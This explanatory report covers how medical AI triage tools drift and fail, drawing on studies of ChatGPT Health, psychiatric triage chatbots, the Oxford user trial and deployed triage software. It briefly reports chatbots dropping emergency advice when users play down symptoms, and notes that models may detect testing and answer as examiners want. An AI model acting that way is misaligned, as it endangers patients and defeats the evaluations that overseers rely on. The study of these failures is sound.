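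Staff may also change how they work in response to an AI tool. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammogram-reading system that radiologists came to rely on so heavily that their own sensitivity fell. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that introducing AI sometimes led to unplanned changes in how clinics scheduled and educated patients.

### Late, missing and redefined answers

How long a hospital must wait to learn whether a prediction was right depends on the outcome being predicted. If a department sees 100 patients a day and its tool predicts death within 30 days, a failure in the tool will affect about 3,000 more patients before the first day's results are complete.

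Some diagnoses are missing from the records because patients go home and never return, and others because staff never run the test that would reveal them. If a tool rates ten patients with small heart attacks as non-urgent and staff measure troponin in only two of them, the records will show two misses instead of ten.

Eye screening is a favourable case because the photograph remains available. About once a quarter, Brant's team could have ophthalmologists grade a random sample of stored images, including those of patients the tool had cleared. Even so, they had correct answers for fewer than one in a hundred of the people screened. An emergency department has no equivalent of the photograph, since experts can reread a discharged patient's notes but cannot go back and run a blood test that nobody ordered.

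The definition of a diagnosis can also change. When American hospitals moved from the ICD-9 disease codes to ICD-10, some diagnoses did not correspond exactly. Competing definitions of sepsis are a larger problem. By Dutta and colleagues' counts, a hospital that switched from Medicare's definition to Sepsis-3 would report about two and a half times as much sepsis, even if its patients and software stayed the same.

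### Calibration decay

A model can keep ranking patients by risk as well as before while its risk estimates become less accurate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Davis and colleagues that followed seven acute kidney injury prediction models over nine years. The models' discrimination stayed stable, but their calibration deteriorated because both the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to the predictors had changed.

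Suppose better care halves the odds of kidney injury for every patient. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so the AUROC hardly changes. But a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, now has odds of 1 to 18, a risk of 5.3%. A hospital that sends alerts at a predicted 10% now accepts up to 18 false alarms for each true case instead of nine, though nobody chose to accept more. If the odds had doubled instead, patients just below the threshold would have an actual risk of 18%, and staff would receive no alert for them.

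Ranking does not always hold up so well. Guan and colleagues also describe four models that predicted, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The models were tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland for 2016 to 2018. They remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually became less accurate. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the same data, had not predicted the decline. In British cardiac surgery, five models tested on data from 2012 to 2019 also deteriorated. These results do not establish a standard lifetime for a clinical model.

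COVID-19 changed risks much faster. In the Massachusetts hospitals that Shappell and colleagues studied, mortality from COVID-19-associated sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study (spring 2020) to 14.9% in the last (late 2022), while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model that had learned the early COVID-19 figure would later have predicted more than twice the true risk for those patients and ranked them above patients with bacterial sepsis who were at equal risk. Checking the model only on bacterial cases would not have revealed the error.

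With a chatbot, the model may also change. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation may be random, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on the same day. A hospital that buys a risk score usually knows which version it has, but a person asking a chatbot about chest pain may not know that the company has replaced the model since last month.

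### Finding the cause

Field records are good evidence that a tool's behaviour changed, and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of the cause. In Thailand, accounts of the rejected images emphasized poor lighting and hurried photography. In India, the tool rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones, which suggests that cloudy lenses or small pupils also matter. Brant and colleagues could not check this because the clinics had not photographed the front of the eye. An experimenter could measure the effect of lighting within a day by photographing the same patients in a bright room and a dark one.

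The change in sepsis alerts is harder to explain because the pandemic, the cancelled operations and the sicker patients all came within weeks of one another, and every hospital in the study had COVID-19 cases. Comparing sites helps a little. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied among smaller ones. A health system could introduce changes it controls, such as a new alert or a revised threshold, at randomly chosen sites first and use the others for comparison, but it cannot do this with an epidemic.

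Field studies also cannot show how often deployed tools fail, because researchers have followed so few of them. Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, believed theirs was the first large report on how an approved AI device for eye disease performed after its release. A hospital that switches off a bad alarm may also publish nothing about it.

| | Laboratory | Clinic |
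|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the shift | The researcher | Usually nobody, or someone with another purpose, such as a software supplier |
| How many factors move | One, if researchers edit the data; many, if they hold out a whole hospital | Several together, some of them unrecorded |
| When the correct answer is known | Before the test | Days to months later, and for some patients never |
| Whether the output affects the outcome | No | Yes, whenever staff or patients act on it |
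| What a fall in measured accuracy can mean | The model copes badly with the new data, or the new cases are harder | Either of these, a change in the definition, or successful treatment |

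## Scripted patient cases put to chatbots

A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis alarm's alerts with patients' outcomes, but researchers outside a chatbot company usually can't see users' conversations or outcomes. They instead test the chatbot on short written cases, called vignettes. Doctors decide how urgently the patient in each vignette needs care, and the researchers score the chatbot's advice against the doctors' judgment.

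The method is quick, and it lets researchers send the same case twice with only one detail changed, which they cannot do in a clinic. But an apparent mistake may not be the chatbot's fault. The written case may omit something a real patient would have mentioned, the doctors may have chosen a debatable answer, or the scoring may have forced a paragraph of advice into a category that does not fit it. All three problems were raised in a 2026 dispute over a single percentage.

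### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026, and a team from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. Each detail had two options, so each vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 960 messages.

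ChatGPT Health had to assign each vignette one of four levels: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to set the reference levels. They gave half the vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. On the single-answer vignettes, ChatGPT Health was correct more often at the middle levels (93% at B and 77% at C) than at the extremes (35% at A and 48% at D).

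The only two scenarios with D as the single correct answer were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Each scenario had two versions with 16 variants each, giving 64 responses. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them.

| Vignette | Responses that chose C instead of D |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
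| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (52%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% miss rate would be about 40% to 63%. But the 16 variants of each vignette are nearly identical. If the four vignettes count as the sample instead, a standard calculation gives an interval of 0% to 100%.

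The figure also depends on which cases the doctors counted as emergencies. For twelve other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a clot in the leg, they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health fell below that range in only 2 of 384 responses, but a stricter panel might have classed some of these scenarios as emergencies and counted every C response to them as a miss.

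The chatbot's explanations suggest what went wrong in the asthma case. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood oxygen was 93% to 94%, and peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 62% of the patient's best. Ramaswamy and colleagues read these results and a raised carbon dioxide level as a sign that the patient's breathing was about to fail. ChatGPT Health repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the DKA case, it called the condition early or mild DKA but still recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

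After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The team concluded that the tool recognizes classic presentations but fails when urgency depends on how an illness is likely to progress. This is plausible, but the under-triaged emergencies covered only two diagnoses, and the team ran the new cases more than two weeks later, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model. Counting all six emergencies together would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192).

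### A companion's reassurance and a crisis banner

ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases became less stable when the message included a remark from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. It moved away from its baseline answer in 13.3% of these messages, compared with 3.3% of messages without the remark. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. The results are better evidence of instability than of false reassurance. The paper describes most of the shifts as going toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 did. In cases with a single correct answer of C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance.

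The team found no significant effect of race or gender either. But with so few errors, the data are compatible with anything from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage for Black patients.

A more troubling finding is that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing its suicide crisis banner, which offers help and links to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For a patient who was considering suicide by a particular method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants of the symptom-only vignette. It never appeared in the version that added normal laboratory results. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the team extended the test to seven scenarios. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, all 41 from 4 of the 14 vignettes.

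Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, because the banner appeared more often for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. That reading depends heavily on one scenario, which produced 23 of the 41 banners and appears as passive suicidal ideation in the case list but as active in the results table. The data support the simpler conclusion that the severity of a case did not predict whether the banner would appear.

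Showing a crisis message is a safety behaviour that depends on detecting danger in the words a person types. If developers taught it from examples, it can fail on unfamiliar messages just as a diagnosis can. Unfamiliarity might explain some of the missing banners, since few suicidal people paste in a table of blood results and a message with one might resemble a routine question about a laboratory report. It cannot explain all of them, because in the scenario that produced most of the banners, the banner appeared 16 of 16 times when the message included results and 7 of 16 times when it did not. The researchers used the ordinary web interface and could only observe whether the banner appeared. In the original pair of vignettes, the triage advice stayed the same when the banner vanished, so a developer who tests only the advice would miss this failure.

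### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

The exam-like prompt told ChatGPT Health to "base your answer only on the information in this message", limited the explanation to 150 words, and required one letter and a confidence percentage. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

One reviewer doubted that patients would write prompts like these and suggested letting the chatbot answer in its own words. The team replied that it had tried no other wording and had chosen letter answers because they make scoring reproducible. The same reviewer later objected that the 16 variants made the test look larger than it was, since most of them hardly affected the answers. Another reviewer expected people in a true emergency to call 911 rather than consult a chatbot. The team answered that ChatGPT Health is available at all hours and accepts urgent questions, and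 that OpenAI's HealthBench test includes emergency referrals.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that 52% is probably a lower bound on real-world error, because their cases were more complete and better organized than real messages. But their prompt forbade the chatbot from asking questions, which real users could answer, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that the company welcomed independent research and continually updated the product, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use it. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but the company's intention has little bearing on what people with chest pain will ask.

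### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they used six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the models one variant of each of the 60 published vignettes, with no reassuring relative and no barrier to care. They also had a language model rewrite every vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content.

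| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. In the original format, every miss came from the symptom-only asthma vignette. In free text, the models also missed some DKA and asthma cases that they had triaged correctly when answering with letters.

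Most of these extra misses occur because the scale has no option for "today", only "now" and then "within 24 to 48 hours". For the symptom-only DKA case, the models typically replied that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two language models then graded each reply with a letter, under instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, and they recorded C. Every under-triage label on the four vignettes in this format was a C. The test therefore counted the reply as a miss, even though a patient with no meter who followed it would have gone to the emergency department.

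By the team's keyword count, 60% of all free-text replies made escalation depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. The test scored these first replies as if the conversation had ended there.

Physicians disagree about whether same-day care is good enough for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy's three physicians agreed closely on the reference levels, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but all three belonged to the study team and one had compiled the guidelines. Only one physician, also a member of the study team, audited the replication, and that physician did not think D was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. The case for D is weaker still in the original study's symptom-only version, which omits the oxygen, peak flow and carbon dioxide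 readings but keeps the same reference level.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that, because each format produced a new response, their design cannot separate two possible causes of the gap between 50% and 21%. The models may have given different advice when they had to choose a letter, or the judges may have scored equivalent advice differently. The formats also differ in other ways, since the original asks for an explanation and the one-letter version forbids one.

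Their data also contain evidence that format was not the only problem. On the asthma vignette with test results, all 12 responses from the newer models chose D under the original instructions. ChatGPT Health had chosen D in only 3 of 16 variants and failed on the variant that the newer models got right. The instructions were identical, so the difference must come from the product or its underlying model, which the original study's log lists as GPT-5 mini.

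Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in the variant they used, and they call this the proper comparison for their own rates. But ChatGPT Health was tested only once on each vignette, and its result on symptom-only asthma was lucky, because it answered D in that variant and C in all 15 others.

Format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment using the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In the first version of the paper, the team reported only this and its companion experiments, and claimed that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The team has since withdrawn the general claim that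 natural conversation restores performance.

Instructions also affect chatbots' scores. GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within one point of each other with the original prompt. When the team put a long instruction to reason like a front-line clinician before the rewritten messages, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, though this was a single run.

### Psychiatric emergencies

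A test with far more emergencies found the opposite pattern of errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) uses 112 vignettes, covering 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as psychosis with a danger to others, at each of four levels of urgency. A language model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist screened them, and a second model turned each into a message of about 560 words, written as if by the patient or someone close to them.

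The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. The confidence interval, 1.8% to 15.9%, is wide because all the chatbots judged the same small set of cases. Of the 786 errors across all urgency levels, 763 were over-triage. Accuracy was 94% for emergencies but only 20% for patients who needed an assessment within a week. The chatbots recommended that most of these patients see a clinician sooner.

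These chatbots mostly ranked the cases in a similar order but set different cutoffs between triage levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The sepsis alarms had the same threshold problem, but members of the public cannot adjust a chatbot's threshold as a hospital can adjust an alarm's. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a simple relabeling rule for each chatbot, which improved accuracy on reworded messages without missing more emergencies. Those messages described the same 112 patients, so the rules still need to be tested on new patients.

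The chatbots' stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 that missed an emergency. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Ramaswamy's team found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy when comparing answers to the same vignette.

In this test, the chatbots did not under-triage more often when they could answer in a sentence, without the four definitions. They recognized 96% of emergencies in that format. The format effect that Fraile Navarro's team found therefore does not hold in every test. It may be strongest in borderline cases, where "today" and "now" are both reasonable advice.

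The percentages make the reference answers look more certain than they are. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and pairs who rated the same vignette agreed 63% of the time (kappa 0.50). They agreed less at the two intermediate levels, so some of the chatbots' errors there may reflect disagreement among clinicians. Among cases that at least 75% of clinicians called emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

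### Details that should not change the answer

Invented patients have no outcomes, a problem that Philip Jarrett's team at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas avoided by starting from real emergency records at two American hospitals. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers paired patients of similar initial severity and asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. All three performed well above chance. The team then added details to the records, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies, and counted how often a model changed its choice.

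Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons between pairs of patients. Only one patient in each pair had later deteriorated, so the researchers knew when a change in a model's choice was harmful. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor turned a model's choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%, though results varied considerably between models. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

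Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that difference may be due to content, because one pair of phrases describes two different medical situations: a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid use disorder and one who injected heroin that day. A doctor might worry more about the second patient, because injecting can cause serious infections, so a model that gives that patient lower priority is hard to defend.

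Patients' own writing also varies. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which draws on work by Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) on how real messages differ, removed the patient's gender or made the tone more colourful, then compared five models with physicians. The physicians are needed as a control because a change of tone can hide or play down a symptom, and a doctor might then reasonably change the advice too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison and finds that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or style changed but the clinical content stayed the same.

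### Sparse training data or an unusual test

One of Ramaswamy's reviewers suggested that ChatGPT Health did badly on very mild and very urgent cases because such cases are rare in its training data. The team accepted this as a possible explanation but couldn't check it without access to the data.

The simple form of this idea fits poorly with the other results. ChatGPT Health recognized every textbook emergency, and the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test were most accurate on emergencies. A narrower version is more plausible. Medical writing probably contains many descriptions of strokes and severe allergic reactions, but fewer of emergencies that are not yet obvious. When chatbots missed an emergency in the psychiatric test, the reason they gave was often that the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent, much as ChatGPT Health noted that the asthma patient could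 speak in full sentences. A system that had learned to associate emergencies with a few classic signs would behave this way. However, a chatbot's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

The way ChatGPT Health was tested seems to account for a large part of its errors on mild cases. For patients who could stay at home, it gave the right answer 66% of the time when it had their test results, and about 5% of the time when it had only their symptoms. With less information and not allowed to ask for more, it usually sent people to a doctor. One of the four mild scenarios was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, for whom the reference answer was to monitor at home. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor in 31 of 32 responses, and a cautious nurse on the telephone might have done the same.

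Other products have done better on the same cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a result in which OpenEvidence, an AI system for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. All its misses were on prompts that gave only symptoms.

An exam-style prompt is a shift from ordinary use, because people at home do not number their options or forbid questions. In related work, Fraile Navarro and colleagues studied smaller models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. Features that respond to medical content were active while the models read the case, whatever the answer format, but inactive when the models picked a letter. The format seems to affect how these models answer more than how they read the case.

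A chatbot may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models can often detect this, but they did not measure whether it affected triage. It could make triage better or worse, since a model might answer more carefully in a test or might give the answer an examiner seems to want.

Testing a chatbot on scripted cases can prove that a failure occurs, and a pair of cases that differ in one detail can show that the detail matters. These tests cannot measure how often a chatbot fails the public, because researchers choose the cases, and the mix of cases differs from the mix of questions the public asks.

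Nearly all these cases also arrive complete, in one message. Accuracy in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice to patients, was 33.5% in rounds where the chatbot did not yet have enough information and 66.9% in rounds where it did, though the two sets of rounds may differ in other ways. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reveals the case in stages, as a triage conversation would, and finds a failure that a one-message case would not expose. Models stay too close to the patient's opening complaint as further evidence comes in.

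Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the chatbot can ask questions and get answers that the researchers wrote in advance. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field. Such tests would show whether a chatbot asks about the inhaler or the glucose reading before it decides.

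## Trials in which people use triage tools

Even when a chatbot asks good questions, how well it works depends on how people answer and what they do with its advice. The most convincing way to measure both is a randomized trial, which assigns people to use the tool or not by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Several of the most favourable results for triage tools come from weaker designs, which compare the same hospitals or people before and after they used the tool.

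### The Oxford chatbot trial

In a trial published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were patients (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included any of them.

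The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots.

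| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

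The control group did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of a correct answer. The four groups did not clearly differ in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of responses were right, and participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a benefit of about five percentage points.

The most quoted figures, 94.9% for the chatbots alone and less than 34.5% for the people using them, are for naming conditions. The gap may overstate how much accuracy was lost when people used the chatbots, because the scoring favours long lists and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For triage, the chatbots alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so there was less accuracy to lose.

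Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded from the Oxford trial and the scripted test of ChatGPT Health that patients should not use public chatbots for triage at present (Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). The trial alone supports a weaker conclusion, because people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who searched the web. The chatbots did not improve that choice, but they did not clearly worsen it.

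### Where the information was lost

On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations. The success rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot made a useful suggestion, and by at least 34 more between that suggestion and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see how the first loss happened. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the opening message, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

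The chatbots made mistakes too. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second, who had also said that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign and ought to affect the answer, but the symptoms the first participant described can also mean meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous anyway.

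The second loss was larger. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", though confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy in the scripted tests.

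This is a simple kind of out-of-distribution failure, because people's messages often lack facts that exam questions and written scenarios include. Bean and colleagues tested the chatbots on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In some cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

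Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients' accuracy on a scenario only weakly predicted how accurately people chose the level of care, and did not predict how accurately they named conditions.

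A likely reason is that the simulated patient was given the whole case and nothing made it leave parts out. Its instructions were to use simple language and not invent symptoms. They did not require it to forget symptoms, misjudge which ones mattered or ignore the advice.

Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, note that simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, so they instructed theirs to push back and play down symptoms. They tested three health chatbots used on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya, running each on a medical model and on a general one (ChatGPT or Claude). Both kinds of model recognized emergencies at first but withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. One model agreed that a baby's reduced movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal".

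The lead authors work for UserTrace, whose simulation platform the study used. The results are good evidence that the failure exists, and the local teams could add safeguards before it affected real patients. The results do not show how often the failure would happen, because the researchers chose how often the simulated users played down their symptoms.

### Newer chatbots

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now old. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may also ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) reports tests of models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but still relies on the Oxford trial for evidence about real users. A better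 chatbot might recover much of the first loss by asking where the pain is. The second loss depends more on how clearly the chatbot ranks its suggestions and whether the person believes it.

Software built for triage may already do better with the public. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial by Kopka and colleagues in which laypeople's triage accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% when they used a symptom checker, with no increase in under-triage. Participants changed their minds about urgency in 27% of cases with the symptom checker and 17% with a general chatbot.

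### How accurately nurses triage

A hospital considering a triage tool needs to know how well its nurses triage without one. The largest baseline comes from the 5.3 million Californian visits that Sax and colleagues examined. Nurses using version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. They put 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention in one of the two most urgent levels, with a specificity of 83.4%.

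The under-triage rate varied threefold between the 21 emergency departments, and the over-triage rate varied 2.5-fold. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged. Patients who took insulin or a related diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk of under-triage, partly because some needed an urgent injection of sugar that the nurse had not foreseen.

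These figures come from a somewhat harsh test of the nurses. Sax and colleagues judged each rating by the treatment the patient later received, which the nurse could not know, and some patients may have got worse only after triage. By their own stricter definition, only a third of the under-triage was clinically meaningful. The Emergency Nurses Association released version 5 of the scale in 2023, after the study period, so nurses' accuracy may have changed since.

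### Recommendations for triage nurses

One of the best results for AI in emergency triage comes from a 2025 before-and-after study by Andrew Taylor and colleagues in three American emergency departments in one health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis of the same data by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes how the tool works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and how they arrived to predict the risk of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It converts these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5 and shows the nurse the reasons. The nurse may choose a different level.

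The comparison covered about 175,000 visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after the tool was introduced at each site. Detection of critical illness rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, according to Cotte and colleagues. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of that 19-minute drop to the tool after adjusting for other factors.

Nurses seem to have detected more of the critically ill patients without rating more patients as urgent overall. Levin's figures imply that the share of patients in the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, while the share in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The conclusion assumes that detection meant a rating in one of the two most urgent levels.

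The study had no randomized control group, and the 180 days before and after each start date fall in different seasons. The three sites adopted the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. The staggered start dates reduce the effects of season and the pandemic but don't remove them. The starting figure of 78.8% is well above the 65.9% that Sax and colleagues found, and the two studies defined critical illness differently. The 17-point gap between 65.9% and the tool's 83.1% therefore doesn't measure the tool's improvement over ordinary nurses.

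Several of the researchers had a commercial interest. Levin works for Danaher, which makes the tool. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) also lists an affiliation with Danaher's subsidiary Beckman Coulter for Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author of Taylor's study.

### A symptom checker in Portugal

Cotte and colleagues followed real patients who used Ada Health's symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Patients said what care they planned to seek, completed the assessment, read the report and then answered the same question again. The researchers later checked medical records and sent surveys to find out what the patients had done. Ada employed several of the researchers, a German ministry paid for the work, and CUF's academic centre audited the statistics.

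Of 33,746 people invited, 1,470 enrolled. The team learned what 721 of them did next, and the table covers the 717 of those who had stated a plan beforehand.

| Level of care | Planned before the assessment | Used afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | none |

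Emergency visits increased in the paper's data, although its discussion section describes a decrease. The increase is not necessarily bad, since doctors judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients had not originally planned to go.

The main favourable result concerns 382 patients who did not go to the emergency department. A panel of doctors, who did not know what the tool had advised, judged that 29.8% of these patients had planned appropriate care and 64.4% received it. Ada's *Care utilization* page advertises this as a 216% increase, although the relative increase is 116%.

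It is unclear how much of the change came from the tool's advice. Immediately after patients read the report, the share with an appropriate plan had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3%. The share with an inappropriate plan had not changed, so the early gain came from people who had been unsure. Most of the improvement came later, after the app had offered appointments and video consultations that patients could book immediately. Convenient booking may have caused much of the improvement, and some patients would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms developed. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes without a control group.

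In the same study, 27 of the 29 patients (93%) who gave up a plan to visit the emergency department were right to do so. The tool had told the other two, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist, to seek emergency care, but they went elsewhere.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. AI Consult is broader than a triage tool because it checks the whole consultation, but it raises the same problem of whether staff act on an alert.

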